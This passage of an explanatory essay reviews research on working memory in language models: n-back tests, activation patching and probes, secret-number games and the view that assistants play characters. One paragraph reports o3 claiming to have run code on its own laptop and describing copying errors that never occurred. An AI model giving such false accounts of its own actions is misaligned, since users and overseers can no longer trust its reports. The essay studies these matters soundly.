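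The bound doesn't explain why n-back scores fall as n grows, because the twentieth letter of a sequence has the same nineteen letters before it at 1-back and at 6-back. Diluted attention could cause the decline only if the model got worse at telling neighbouring positions apart as n increased.

### Why one layer struggles and two layers succeed

Gong and Zhang blamed diluted attention after training very small transformers from scratch. Each had one layer with one attention head (a layer normally runs several in parallel, each making its own query-key comparisons) and lacked the feed-forward network that usually follows attention. For each n, they trained 50 models on 800 sequences of 24 letters labelled with the correct answers, then tested them on 200 other sequences. Accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as n rose from 1 to 6.

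During training, accuracy improved as attention gradually concentrated on the letter n places back. Gong and Zhang measured how widely attention was spread by adding up its entropy, −Σ a log a, over all the positions in a sequence. The entropy at one position is 0 if a single letter gets all the attention, and about 3.2 if 24 letters share it equally. The total rose with n while accuracy fell, and they inferred that the spreading might cause the decline, though a correlation cannot establish this. They also tried versions with two layers or several heads, and most of these were more than 95% accurate at every n. They took the slight decline that remained as evidence of an inherent limit in transformers, though scores that high seem to be evidence against one.

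Dongyu Gong, who led that study and the early n-back tests on ChatGPT, returned to the one-layer model in 2026 and found a more basic problem with it. Even if attention finds the right letter, the model can't compare it with the current one. The model's output is a weighted average of one vector per letter, and its decision is a sum of one number per letter. Let f be the number for the current letter and g the number for the letter n back, and suppose the only letters are K and T. The two possible matches total f(K) + g(K) and f(T) + g(T), and the two possible non-matches total f(K) + g(T) and f(T) + g(K). Both pairs add up to the same amount, so no threshold can have both matches above it and both non-matches below it.

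A one-layer model can get around this only if the letters affect where it attends. It might attend more to the letter n back when that letter matches the current one. To test this, Gong took 720 trained one-layer models and forced their attention onto a fixed mixture of the current letter and the letter n back, the only two letters the task requires. Their d' dropped to within 0.07 of zero at every n.

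In the 300 models with the original design, the gap between the attention scores for the correct position and its neighbours did not shrink steadily as n grew. It was 4.5 at 1-back, 6.7 at 5-back and 3.6 at 6-back, and it had almost no correlation with d' (−0.05). The difference in attention to the target between matches and non-matches predicted d' much better (0.62). Competition for attention still affects these models, because their scores improved and declined less with n when Gong replaced softmax with a rule under which positions do not compete. But the models did not need sharper attention, since sharpening it made them worse from 1-back to 5-back.

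With two layers, a transformer can first fetch the letter and then compare it. This depends on the residual stream, a running vector for each position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. For example, at the seventh letter of the 2-back sequence K T K K R T K, a head in the first layer uses position to attend to the fifth letter, R. It adds a code for R to the vector at the seventh position, which then contains codes for both K and R. The second layer, or a feed-forward network after the first layer, can then test whether the two letters are the same, and the other letters no longer interfere.

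When Gong trained such models, the decline disappeared. Across three common position encodings, d' was between 4.5 and 7.2 at every n from 1 to 6. A single model trained on all six distances, with a cue giving n, reached 7.7 to 7.8. Even at a d' of 4.5, a model with no bias towards either answer gets about 99% of both matches and non-matches right.

Two-layer models failed if they used ALiBi or had no position code, with a d' of only 1.3 to 1.8 at every n. ALiBi is a position code that favours nearer tokens, so a head using it can pick out the most recent K but not whatever letter is three places back. The theory had predicted trouble from 2-back onwards, so the failure at 1-back was a surprise. Gong later studied three families of language models, GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, which all use kinds of position code that had worked.

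Recurrent networks, which compress the past into a state of fixed size, gave mixed results. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, did the task almost perfectly up to 6-back with a state of 512 numbers, but with only 32 numbers its d' fell from 8.2 to 1.8. The d' of a selective state-space model, a newer design, fell from 8.2 to 2.9 even with 512 numbers. So mechanisms other than softmax attention can also produce this kind of decline.

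### Do pretrained models find the right letter?

In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to solve working-memory tasks perfectly. They asked why a varied set of pretrained language models, with dozens of layers, still did worse as the load increased. The pretrained models' errors also leaned towards recent items, as people's do.

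In what Gong calls the precision account, attention spills over from the target letter to its neighbours, so the model reads the wrong letter. In the interference account, attention reaches the right letter, but information about other letters gets mixed into the decision. Xiong and colleagues favour interference. They found that models' activations represent several items in overlapping patterns, and that to answer correctly a model has to suppress the items it doesn't need rather than simply copy the relevant one from the context. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* gives a similar reason to expect limits even in a system that stores its input perfectly: items can interfere with one another while the system manipulates them.

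Both accounts predict errors on lures, so they can't be distinguished by behaviour alone. Gong therefore measured attention and activations in 15 pretrained models (seven Pythia, four GPT-2 and four Qwen2.5), ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a one-sentence instruction, three solved sequences and then the test sequence, with a letter and its answer on each line. The earlier answers were always correct, so the model's own mistakes could not cause it to switch to an easier task, as happened with some models in Hu and Lewis's tests.

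Gong recorded how strongly each model preferred "m" (match) to "-" (no match), and counted the answer as a match if this preference exceeded a threshold chosen on 200 separate sequences. This kept a general bias towards "no match" from lowering a model's score. Each model then completed 1,000 test sequences at each n. The median d' fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. An unbiased participant with the same d' would be correct about 90% of the time at 1-back and 60% at 6-back. The d' of the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, fell from 4.28 to 1.15. At 2-back, the median model accepted 79% of the lures that were one place away from the target, but only 4% of other non-matches.

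Gong used activation patching to find the parts of a model that do this task. The 2-back sequences K T K and R T K differ only in the first letter, but the last letter is a match only in K T K. An experimenter runs the model on both, copies the output of one attention head from the first run into the second, and lets the later layers continue. Suppose the preference for "m" is +2 in the first run and −2 in the second, and the copied output moves the second run to 0. That head has recovered half the difference between the runs. In the real models, one head usually dominated. At 2-back, it recovered between 16% and 73% of the difference, depending on the model.

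Gong then examined where the five most important heads attended when a model missed a true match. In the median model, a neighbouring line got more attention than the target's line on only 16% of misses at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back. The precision account predicts that attention should be on the wrong line in most misses.

In most misses, attention had therefore reached the target, and the error arose afterwards. A classifier trained on correct trials could read an answer from the outputs of those five heads. In roughly half the misses (41–57%, depending on n), these outputs already indicated the wrong answer. In another 27–43%, they indicated the right answer, but later layers lost it.

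Qwen2.5 14B is an important exception to these medians, since a neighbouring line got more attention on 68% of its misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. So in the largest model, most misses fit the precision account, at least judging by those five heads. They may be a poor sample, because larger models seem to spread the task over more heads. When Gong disabled the ten most important heads, d' fell by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but by only 0.21 in Qwen2.5 14B. Gong also had to leave out GPT-2 Large, because its most important heads attended neither to the target's line nor to the lines beside it.

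In 91–96% of false alarms to lures, attention did land in the wrong place, with a neighbouring line, usually the lure's own, getting more than the target line. The heads seem to attend to whichever earlier line contains the current letter. That works for a true match, where the line is n places back, but a lure line also contains the current letter, so to reject it the model has to detect that the letter is at the wrong distance.

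The small two-layer transformer works in the opposite order, first finding the letter at the right distance and then checking whether it matches the current one. Pretrained models may search by content instead because that is more useful for predicting ordinary text. A name or an unusual word often recurs, and its earlier uses help predict what follows it, but a word is rarely useful just because it is exactly three places back.

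### Information that the answer does not use

Gong used linear probes to test whether a model that accepts a lure has any record of where the matching letter was. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations and outputs a category. Gong trained probes on the residual stream at the current letter, at nine depths in the network, to tell matches from lures. In both cases the current letter has appeared before, so only the distance differs. Gong trained and tested the probes on separate sequences, so they could not succeed by memorising particular ones.

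The measure was the probability that a randomly chosen match would score higher than a randomly chosen lure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 2-back, the model's own preference for "m" had a median of 0.63, while the best probe reached 1.00. At 3-back, the figures were 0.58 and 0.98. When the models wrongly accepted a lure, the probe still identified it as a lure 95% of the time at 2-back and 86% at 3-back.

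The probes performed at chance at the input to the network, before any attention had taken place. The current letter's initial vector contains nothing about earlier letters, so success there would have meant the test was flawed. The information about distance must therefore come from the model's layers. It was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the output.

But a successful probe doesn't show that the model could easily have given the right answer. Gong trained the probe to separate matches from lures using many labelled examples, while the model had only an instruction and three solved sequences. Later layers might not be set up to read the information in the form the probe found. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap, in which models form a representation from the context but have trouble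 using it. The network contained a record of the distance that the answer barely reflected, but it would be misleading to say that the model "knew" the lure was false.

### Removing the competition

To find out what causes the errors, Gong changed the models' activations at 2-back, 3-back and 4-back and measured d' again. Gong excluded two combinations of model and n in which the unaltered model was already close to chance, which left 43, though some checks covered fewer.

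| Change | Median change in d' |
|---|---|
| Replace the outputs of the ten most important heads with their averages | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |
| Sharpen attention in the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten attention in those three heads | −0.32 |
| Remove half of the information about which letters the non-targets are | +0.60 |
| Remove the same share of a random set of directions | −0.03 |
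| Remove information about which letter the target is | −1.54 |

Replacing a head's output with its average removes the information it carries about the current sequence but keeps its typical size and direction. The large loss shows that the heads found by patching matter for the task. The comparison with random heads shows that the damage does not come merely from disturbing those layers. Pythia 70M is an exception because it lost more than a point of d' even when Gong replaced random heads. It has so few heads that a random ten probably includes important ones.

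To sharpen attention, Gong divided the scores by 0.67 before the softmax, which makes every gap between scores about 1.5 times as large. A letter that had 20% of the target's weight would then have about 9%. If the heads were attending to the right letter but also giving too much weight to its neighbours, sharpening should have helped considerably, but it added only 0.05. When Gong adjusted every head in the model at once, slight flattening worked best in 19 of 30 cases and sharpening in only 2.

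To remove information about the other letters, Gong first averaged the activations for each of the 20 letters. The differences between these averages define 19 directions in which activations vary with the identity of the letter. Gong then halved the components in those directions, at every layer, for every earlier letter except the target. It was still clear that each position held a letter, but harder to tell which one. This raised d' in 42 of the 43 cases. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, whose median rate fell from 23% to 9% at 2-back and 3-back, while the hit rate hardly changed.

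The largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, gained the most. Its d' at 3-back rose from 1.60 to 3.38, well above the 2.42 it achieved unaided at 2-back. Removing the other letters' identities also tended to help larger models more. Xiong and colleagues had already improved performance with a more limited intervention of the same kind. When Gong repeated that intervention, the median gain was 0.11.

Gong explains the gains with a simple model of the decision. Let S be how far apart the target's letter alone would put the model's responses to matches and non-matches. Let β be the amount the other letters add to that separation, which is negative when lures push non-matches towards "match". Let σ_D be the spread in the responses that comes from the other letters, and σ_z the spread that comes from everything else. Removing a fraction α of the other letters' content gives

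d'(α) = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²)

In an invented example with S = 2, β = −0.8, σ_D = 1 and σ_z = 0.6, d' is 1.2/1.17, or about 1.0, when nothing is removed. Removing half the other letters' content raises the numerator to 1.6 and lowers the denominator to 0.78, so d' doubles to about 2.0. The formula predicts that removing everything would help even more. But in the real models, complete removal gave a smaller median gain (0.46) than half removal (0.60), so the formula is incomplete.

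These results show that the other letters cause many of the errors, but not how. Gong altered the letters at every layer, including those where the important heads' attention is computed. Blurring a lure's identity will reduce the attention it gets from a head that matches on that letter, so the intervention could improve both where attention goes and what the model does with the result. The failure of sharpening doesn't rule out misdirected attention, because if a head already gives most of its attention to a lure, sharpening will only give the lure more. Gong's intervention also requires knowing which letter is the target, so it can't serve as a remedy in ordinary use.

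Another possibility is that the models were doing an easier task, such as reporting whether the current letter had appeared recently. A model doing that would accept most lures at nearby distances and reject letters that had not appeared. It might still compute the distance, as the probe found, without using it. Blurring the other letters would also improve its score, because the target would become the only recent letter it could clearly recognise. Gong found that a different k-back rule fitted the answers better than the intended one in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at 4-back or beyond. But this check could have missed the easier task, because "the same letter, somewhere nearby" isn't a k-back rule. The explanation accounts less well for the true matches that the models missed, about a fifth of the total at 2-back and 3-back.

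### A failure without an assistant

GPT-2, released more than three years before ChatGPT, and the Pythia base models never went through post-training, so they have no assistant character that might be acting forgetful. Yet both accept lures, do worse as n grows, and improve when an experimenter blurs the competing letters, so the assistant character can't be necessary for this kind of error. In Pythia, most of the ability to do 2-back appeared between training steps 1,000 and 8,000, while the network was learning only to predict text.

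The transformer design cannot be the whole explanation either, since two layers are enough when researchers train them for the task, and the pretrained models in Gong's study have between 6 and 48. The remaining explanation is that ordinary language training produces weights that use the information badly or apply the wrong rule to it. In either case, the failure is learned before any assistant exists.

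The experiments with two-layer models refute the claim that attention makes n-back impossible, and Hu and Lewis's results with Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose transformer, also count against it. But the two-layer experiments don't prove that a general language model could do the task as well as a specialist. The two-layer models only have to do n-back, whereas a language model has to use the same activations to represent grammar, facts and style, so it may have to store items in overlapping patterns. Xiong and colleagues suggest that brains and language models share the problem of selecting one item among competing ones.

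The other serious objection is that base models have no assistant character but still imitate people. Human writers forget things and make mistakes, so a base model might predict that the person doing the n-back task will too. Its errors would then be a kind of habit, learned from human writers in general rather than from the assistant character.

Gong's prompts make this unlikely. By the last letter of a test sequence, the model has seen 95 answers, all correct, including those in the three solved sequences. A model that imitated the writer well would predict that the next answer is correct too. Someone who fell for 79% of lures would get three in a row right only about once in a hundred attempts.

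Suppose the model nonetheless predicted occasional human error, with the writer answering "m" on 10% of lures and 90% of matches. It would then give "-" the higher probability on lures and "m" the higher probability on matches, so its probabilities would still separate the two almost perfectly. To separate them as poorly as it did, the model would have to predict that the writer was nearly as likely to answer "m" on a lure as on a match, and nothing in the prompt suggests a writer who makes that many errors.

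The one-layer transformers and the selective state-space model also performed worse as n grew, even though they learned only from letter sequences with correct answers. The cause may be different in a pretrained model, but these results show that a human-like decline can arise without imitating humans.

The assistant character could still affect memory errors in models that have one. Gong ran the test as a chat, with one letter per message, on the post-trained Instruct versions of at least three Qwen2.5 sizes up to 7 billion parameters. Their d' fell from 1.8–2.0 at 1-back to 0.4–0.7 at 6-back. The base versions of the same sizes scored 2.6–3.2 and 0.5–0.8 in the original list format. The Instruct models' lower scores at 1-back might reflect their post-training, but the change from a list to a chat could also explain them.

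### From letters to conversations

Almost all the evidence from inside models comes from one task, n-back with random letters. Xiong and colleagues found that models with better working memory also do better on standard benchmarks, which suggests that the weakness is not limited to n-back. But better training could improve both working memory and benchmark scores without one depending on the other.

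People using an assistant usually ask for information by its content rather than its position. Gur-Arieh (2026), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied this kind of retrieval in nine models, using ten tasks that require recalling which items in a text belong together. The models combined three mechanisms in a consistent way, and a simplified account of that combination reproduced their next-token predictions with 95% agreement. The account also worked on much longer passages of open-ended text. This suggests researchers can trace retrieval in more natural settings than a list of letters, though models may make errors in those settings for different reasons.

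Interference persists in models far larger than those Gong examined internally. *Unable to Forget* found that accuracy on the latest value of a repeatedly updated item fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of interference, in models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters. In the tests by Chattaraj and Raj, model size explained 49% of the variation in how well models recalled the first value despite later ones, but only 6% of the variation in how well they recalled the latest value despite earlier ones. When models failed on the latest value, they tended to give an earlier one instead, much as a model in an n-back test accepts a lure. These studies measured answers rather than activations, so the resemblance may be superficial.

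The models in Gong's study also had to answer in the next token. Most current assistants can reason in writing before they answer, so a weakness in immediate answers may not affect their final replies. It could still matter if nothing prompts the model to check its answer.

Those models also couldn't ask a question, since they could only answer "m" or "-". The lure errors are wrong judgements, and they don't explain why an assistant would ask again for something it was told. In the dinner conversation, the closest equivalent to a lure is the sister who can't eat shellfish. An assistant that confused her with the guest who has the nut allergy would be more likely to offer a menu that leaves out prawns but includes an almond cake than to ask about allergies.

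## Holding something in mind that was never written down

In the n-back tests, every letter the model needed was still in the context. Asking a model to pick a secret dessert at turn three and name it later is a harder test, because unless the model reasons in writing, the context contains no dessert for it to look up.

### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues make their argument with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes-or-no questions to identify it. Suppose a model says it has thought of something, then tells the user that the thing is alive, is smaller than a dog and can't fly. A person in the model's place would check each question against the object, but a model could pick answers that fit its earlier ones. A mouse, a lizard and a daisy all fit these three answers.

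The difference can show when the user gives up and asks what the object was. Many chat programs let the user regenerate a reply, which runs the model again on the same text and draws new tokens. Shanahan and colleagues report that the model will sometimes name a different object the second time, one that also fits all its answers. Someone who had thought of a mouse at the start would name the mouse both times. Shanahan and colleagues give no counts, and they describe their paper as mainly about base models, although their example is ChatGPT.

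Regenerating the answer is better at showing that the model hadn't chosen an object than at showing that it had. If the model names a mouse on one run and a lizard on the next, nothing at the earlier positions settled the answer, because those positions are identical in both runs. If it names a mouse every time, it may have stored a mouse, or a mouse may be the most probable answer given the clues. After enough questions, only one object will fit the clues, whether or not the model stored one.

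A model trained to write as a helpful assistant will give a high probability to announcing that it has thought of something, because that is what a willing player would say. The announcement describes the character's state of mind, and the network may contain nothing that corresponds to it. A character habit could therefore make an assistant seem to remember something the model never had, as well as seem to forget something the model can read.

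### Asking about one number two thousand times

Huang and colleagues tested this suspicion in three experiments. In the first, the user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. The researchers wrote the assistant's reply themselves, in which the assistant claims to have thought of a number. The user then asks for a yes or no answer to whether the number is 1. They ran this 200 times for each model, then did the same for each number from 2 to 10.

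Let p₁ be the share of runs in which the model answers yes to 1, and so on up to p₁₀. An honest player with one number in mind should give

p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ = 1

because only one of the ten questions deserves a yes. Of the 17 models, 11 had sums below 0.05, and seven of those never answered yes at all. Three came close to 1: Llama 3.1 8B at 0.98, the August 2024 release of GPT-4o at 1.085, and Llama 3.1 405B at 1.195.

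A sum of 0 means the model denied all ten numbers, so its answers can't have been honest reports of a number it had chosen. The model may still have been able to choose one, since it may have been judging how likely each guess was to be right. It also didn't lie about having chosen a number, because the researchers wrote the line that said so.

A sum near 1 is weak evidence too. A model with no number in mind that answers yes one time in ten, whatever the question, also scores 10 × 0.1 = 1. So does a model that picks a new number each time it is asked and then answers honestly. Reasoning models could easily do this, because they write before they answer.

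Borrowing this test from people creates another problem. A person who plays the game many times picks different numbers, so we'd expect a spread of yes rates. But all 2,000 runs of a model began with the same text, so a model that stored a 7 there stored a 7 every time. If it answered honestly, it would say yes to 7 in all 200 runs and never to any other number. A stored choice would therefore produce one rate of 1 and nine rates of 0, and a plausible-looking spread that sums to 1 is evidence against a stored choice.

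When models did answer yes, they strongly favoured 7. They could have learned this preference from people, who also favour 7 when asked for a number, so it doesn't show that the models had stored a 7. GPT-4o's good score looks like luck given its results with other ranges. Its sum was 2.025 when the number could be from 1 to 9, and 0.08 when it could be from 1 to 20. When the only choices were 1 and 2, it answered no to both every time.

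Huang and colleagues found no trend with size or training and concluded that the architecture was at fault. But two other releases of GPT-4o scored 0, and Llama 3.3 70B scored about 0.05 while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.465. Differences this large between releases of the same model, or between models of the same family and size, are more likely to come from training.

### Contradictions, and a trick with four numbers

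The second experiment is a version of twenty questions with up to 250 questions. The model is asked to imagine an object and compare it with others by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. A trial ends in failure when two answers contradict each other, for instance if the object is heavier than an elephant but lighter than a cat. GPT-4o mini failed all 200 trials, usually after 20 to 30 questions, while GPT-4o passed 27.

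Huang and colleagues reasoned that a model with no object in mind has to keep its answers consistent by checking all the previous ones, which gets harder as they accumulate. If so, telling the model what the object is should remove most of the difficulty. They tested this by naming the object for GPT-4o in every question. In other trials, they gave it the correct order of the comparison objects, to rule out errors caused by not knowing which things are heavier or harder.

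| What GPT-4o received | Failed trials out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 173 |
| The order of the comparison objects | 194 |
| The name of its object in every question | 158 |
| Both | 145 |

Naming the object helped, especially when the model also had the order, but GPT-4o still failed 158 of 200 trials in which it had nothing unwritten to remember. The pass mark is so strict that a tiny error rate per question can produce these totals. If every question carried the same risk r of a contradiction, the chance of passing would be (1 − r)²⁵⁰. Passing 27 trials out of 200 corresponds to a risk of about 0.8% per question, and passing 42 to about 0.6%. The real risk wasn't constant, since GPT-4o's failures peaked between 30 and 40 questions, but the calculation shows that naming the object changed the error rate very little. The task mostly measures whether a model can make hundreds of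 comparisons without a mistake.

The third experiment adapts a magic trick. The user asks the model to think of four numbers, repeat them in the same order, and then move, insert and discard some. Suppose the numbers are 2, 5, 7 and 9. Repeating them gives 2 5 7 9 2 5 7 9, and moving the first to the end gives 5 7 9 2 5 7 9 2. The next step moves the first three somewhere into the middle, which leaves a 2 at each end. The user has the model set the first 2 aside, and the remaining steps eliminate everything except the other 2. Whatever the four numbers were, the number set aside and the last one left must match.

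Llama 3.1 405B gave matching numbers in 39 of 150 trials when it had to answer directly. No other model had more than 20 matches, and the three GPT-4o releases had between 0 and 4. Even 39 matches are not evidence of memory, because a model that made up both numbers independently, and said 7 half the time, would match in at least a quarter of trials. A model that recognised the trick could also say "7 and 7" without having chosen four numbers.

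With written reasoning, ordinary models scored between 3% and 33%. Among models trained to reason at length, o4-mini scored 36%, o3-mini 97% and DeepSeek-R1 100%. Here too the researchers had written all the assistant's earlier replies. R1 probably chose its four numbers after the last question, wrote them down and worked through the steps, which requires no memory from one turn to the next.

GPT-4.1 has no score because it mostly failed to finish. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model "incorrectly assuming that the necessary numerical inputs are missing". But the context contained no numbers, so unless GPT-4.1 had stored some in its activations, it was right that it didn't have them. A user who had just read the assistant's claim to have four numbers would still think it had forgotten them.

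### Where an unwritten choice could be kept

One place the model could hold the choice is in its stored keys and values, which could encode panna cotta from turn three on. But not every layer could use it at turn nine, because a layer can read only what the layers below it produced at earlier positions. If panna cotta first appears in layer 40 at turn three, layers 41 and up can use it at turn nine, but layer 10 can't. So few layers could use a choice that formed very late in the network.

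Hidden reasoning is the other place, and it is much more dependable, though it helps only while the software keeps it. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an agent could easily overcome the problem by recording its object in a private monologue, or in encoded form in the visible conversation.

Discarding the reasoning also removes its indirect traces. When the model wrote "I've chosen one", the activations at those words could draw on the reasoning just before them, which named the dessert. On the next turn, the software runs the shortened conversation through the model, which computes new activations for "I've chosen one" using only the text that is left. That text includes the assistant's claim to have chosen but not the name of the dessert. If the assistant then names a different one, the cause is the missing text.

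Huang and colleagues put their reasoning models in nearly the same position. They wrote the assistant's reply themselves, so o3-mini and R1 could not note a number in hidden reasoning before claiming to have one. The models could reason only after they received the yes-or-no question. The finding that reasoning models did no better at number guessing therefore applies to models without their notes, and is only weak evidence about products that keep them. Also, the newest model in the study dates from April 2025.

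### Signs of an early choice in Claude

If a model stores a choice in its activations, researchers may be able to find it there. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that Anthropic's Claude models were ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the last layer, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

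J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ(t) is the activation vector at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and converting the result into token scores, as the network does with its last layer, gives a ranked list of the words that such an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange", which appeared in neither the instruction nor the sentence. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. So a model can hold an unwritten result while it writes something else. It may not do this deliberately, though, because mentioning the topic or the sum in the prompt worked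 almost as well as an instruction to focus on it, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference.

The model's choice of a word can also affect what it writes before that word. Given a first line of verse ending in "night", the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped the activation pattern for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The planned rhyme had affected the word before it, which changed from "coming" to "morning". But the model only had to keep that plan for one line.

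In the experiment closest to the secret dessert, Gurnee and colleagues wrote seven prompts asking the model to think of an item from some category and not reveal it yet. They checked whether the item the model eventually named was already in the lens while the model was reading the request. In the post-trained model it was at or near the top, but in the base model it typically appeared only once the assistant was replying.

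That result counts against the idea that an assistant always invents its answer at the moment of the reveal. It is weaker evidence that the model had committed to an answer. If "elephant" is the animal the model most readily produces after such a request, it could rank first in the lens early on and also be the most probable answer later, without the model having stored it as its choice. Gurnee and colleagues also don't report a game in which the model had to answer questions about the item before naming it, which would test whether it keeps to one choice when other items are also plausible.

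The researchers do have evidence that later positions can read unwritten content from earlier ones. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and wrote the beginning of a reply in which the assistant claimed to have detected one. Without further intervention, the model most often completed the claim with "elephant", a word the lens had already shown while the model was reading the user's message. When the researchers added the pattern for another concept, such as lightning, to the activations at the user's message, the model named that concept in most trials, and only at the point in the reply where the concept belonged.

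To see how the concept got there, they disabled the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that seemed best suited to passing such patterns between positions. The model then reported the implanted concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Disabling random heads in the same layers didn't lower the rate. As in the number-guessing test, the assistant's claim was pre-written, but here its completion depended on something stored earlier that appeared nowhere in the text. This makes it hard to argue that the transformer design prevents such storage. However, the researchers had implanted the concept artificially and asked for it almost at once, so the experiment shows that the route exists but not how often a model uses it in conversation.

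The difference between the base and post-trained models may also explain part of the disagreement with Shanahan and colleagues, whose argument was mainly about base models. Gurnee and colleagues found the same difference with other kinds of prompts. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the post-trained model's lens showed words such as "unsafe" while the model was still reading the message, and the base model's did not. Post-training seems to make the model prepare the assistant's response earlier. If this preparation includes choosing the secret item, post-training makes the assistant's claim to have chosen one more likely to be true.

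### How much can be active at once

Gurnee and colleagues also estimated how much the lens could detect at one position. They approximated each activation as a sum of the patterns for individual words, adding patterns until another one helped no more than a random pattern would. In the middle and later layers, this took about 25 patterns at a typical position. Several patterns might together represent one idea, such as those for "whale", "ocean" and "swimming", so the number of ideas may be smaller.

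A better count of separate ideas came from having the model read lists of 80 words. A word counted as active if it ranked in the lens's top 25 at any relevant layer. With unrelated words, about six of those already read were active at any point, and usually only one or two at a single layer. The number stayed level as the list went on, with older words dropping out. With words from one category, nearly the whole list was active after the first few words, including words the model hadn't reached yet, so the model was evidently representing the category. When the list moved from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the lens within a few words.

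Six is close to the limits that Miller and Cowan proposed for people, but Gurnee and colleagues note that attention can still retrieve a word the lens no longer shows, so the model doesn't have to keep everything active. The patterns also accounted for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations, so the model represents far more at each position than the lens can identify.

Some kinds of content did compete. When the researchers asked the model to think about citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, both topics were active at the same token about as often as expected by chance. When they paired citrus fruits with a sum, the two overlapped less often than chance. Where one was active, the other was active 9% of the time, compared with an expected 29%. The answer to the sum still appeared somewhere in the copied sentence in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the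 sum was the only task.

Writing reduces this dependence on what is active. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest patterns at each position, Sonnet 4.5's scores fell much less when it worked through school maths problems in writing than when it answered the same problems directly. In the secret dessert example, similar competition could keep panna cotta from being active while the model works out how many eggs to buy. If the model stored the choice at turn three, attention could still recover it later. If it never chose a dessert, there is no choice in the activations to recover, and the assistant will probably name a dessert anyway.

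## Experiments that change the character

If an assistant forgets because it is playing a character who forgets, the same weights should remember better or worse when the model plays a different character. Researchers have changed the character both by instructing the model and by altering its activations, but not to explain why assistants ask again about things the user has already told them, such as an allergy.

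### The case for the character view

To predict human text well in pre-training, a network has to predict people's mistakes too, such as those of the hopeless waiter in the comic sketch. Its characters can therefore be as incapable as the text requires, but not more capable than the network itself.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* that researchers can't study a model directly, because some speaker is always answering the questions. In their view, what people call a model's abilities are "the capabilities of the persona simulated via the model". In their example, ChatGPT's usual character got a simple sum right, but when the prompt made GPT-4 play a father without a calculator, the father behaved as if he couldn't work out the exact answer.

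Jiří Milička, who led that study, goes further in his own 2024 paper, *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*. He argues that saying a language model "cannot" do something means only that nobody has found a character, based on that model, who can.

Taken literally, this would make it impossible to demonstrate a memory limit, since a more capable character might always be found. But Milička accepts that networks have limits. For example, their characters struggle to count letters because the network receives text as tokens. Milička and colleagues mention an early OpenAI model that could imitate a maths teacher quite well but failed at arithmetic beyond a certain difficulty, whichever character it was playing. Shanahan and colleagues say that a model's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all the characters it can produce.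 So if any character recalls the nut allergy, the model can recall it, but one character's failure doesn't show that the model can't.

Assistants also show human failings that nobody seems to have trained into them. Marks and colleagues cite a report that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made mistakes along the way, such as miscopying a number that had wrapped onto a second line. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it panicked. Marks and colleagues think the network is predicting how a person in the Assistant's position would behave. If an assistant can report a copying error that never happened, perhaps it can also act as though it has forgotten an allergy that is still in the context.

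That last step goes further than the theory's proponents do. None of them claims that an assistant loses track of a conversation because its character is forgetful. Shanahan and colleagues come closest with the game of twenty questions, but the object in that game was never in the text. Marks and colleagues mention memory only to suggest that developers might want an assistant to be comfortable without persistent memories, a trait rare in fiction. Milička observes that a human-like character will assume it has long-term memory. An assistant that imitated a person in this way would overestimate its memory, so it would be more likely to claim false memories than to ask for a reminder.

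### GPT-4 as a small child

Milička and colleagues tested whether a character can be less capable than the model behind it. They worried that as models improved, people might not get the full benefit because the models were imitating someone with human limits. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six because psychologists know a good deal about what children can do at each age.

The children took false-belief tests, which check whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken. The researchers wrote a parent's lines and the model wrote the child's replies. In one test, a puppet called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent asks where Maxi will look. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi didn't see the move. In the other test, the child finds pencils in a candy box and is asked what a twin sister, who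 hasn't seen inside, will expect to find. Real children improve quickly between the ages of two and a half and five and a half, and most pass by four and a half.

Across 1,296 trials, the researchers set the child's age in three ways. Some prompts stated it. Others had the model first explain, as an expert in child development, how children come to understand other minds. The rest gave no age but began with about 100 lines of real conversation with a child of the intended age. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both answered more accurately and used more complex language as the simulated child got older. GPT-4 generally followed the development of real children more closely.

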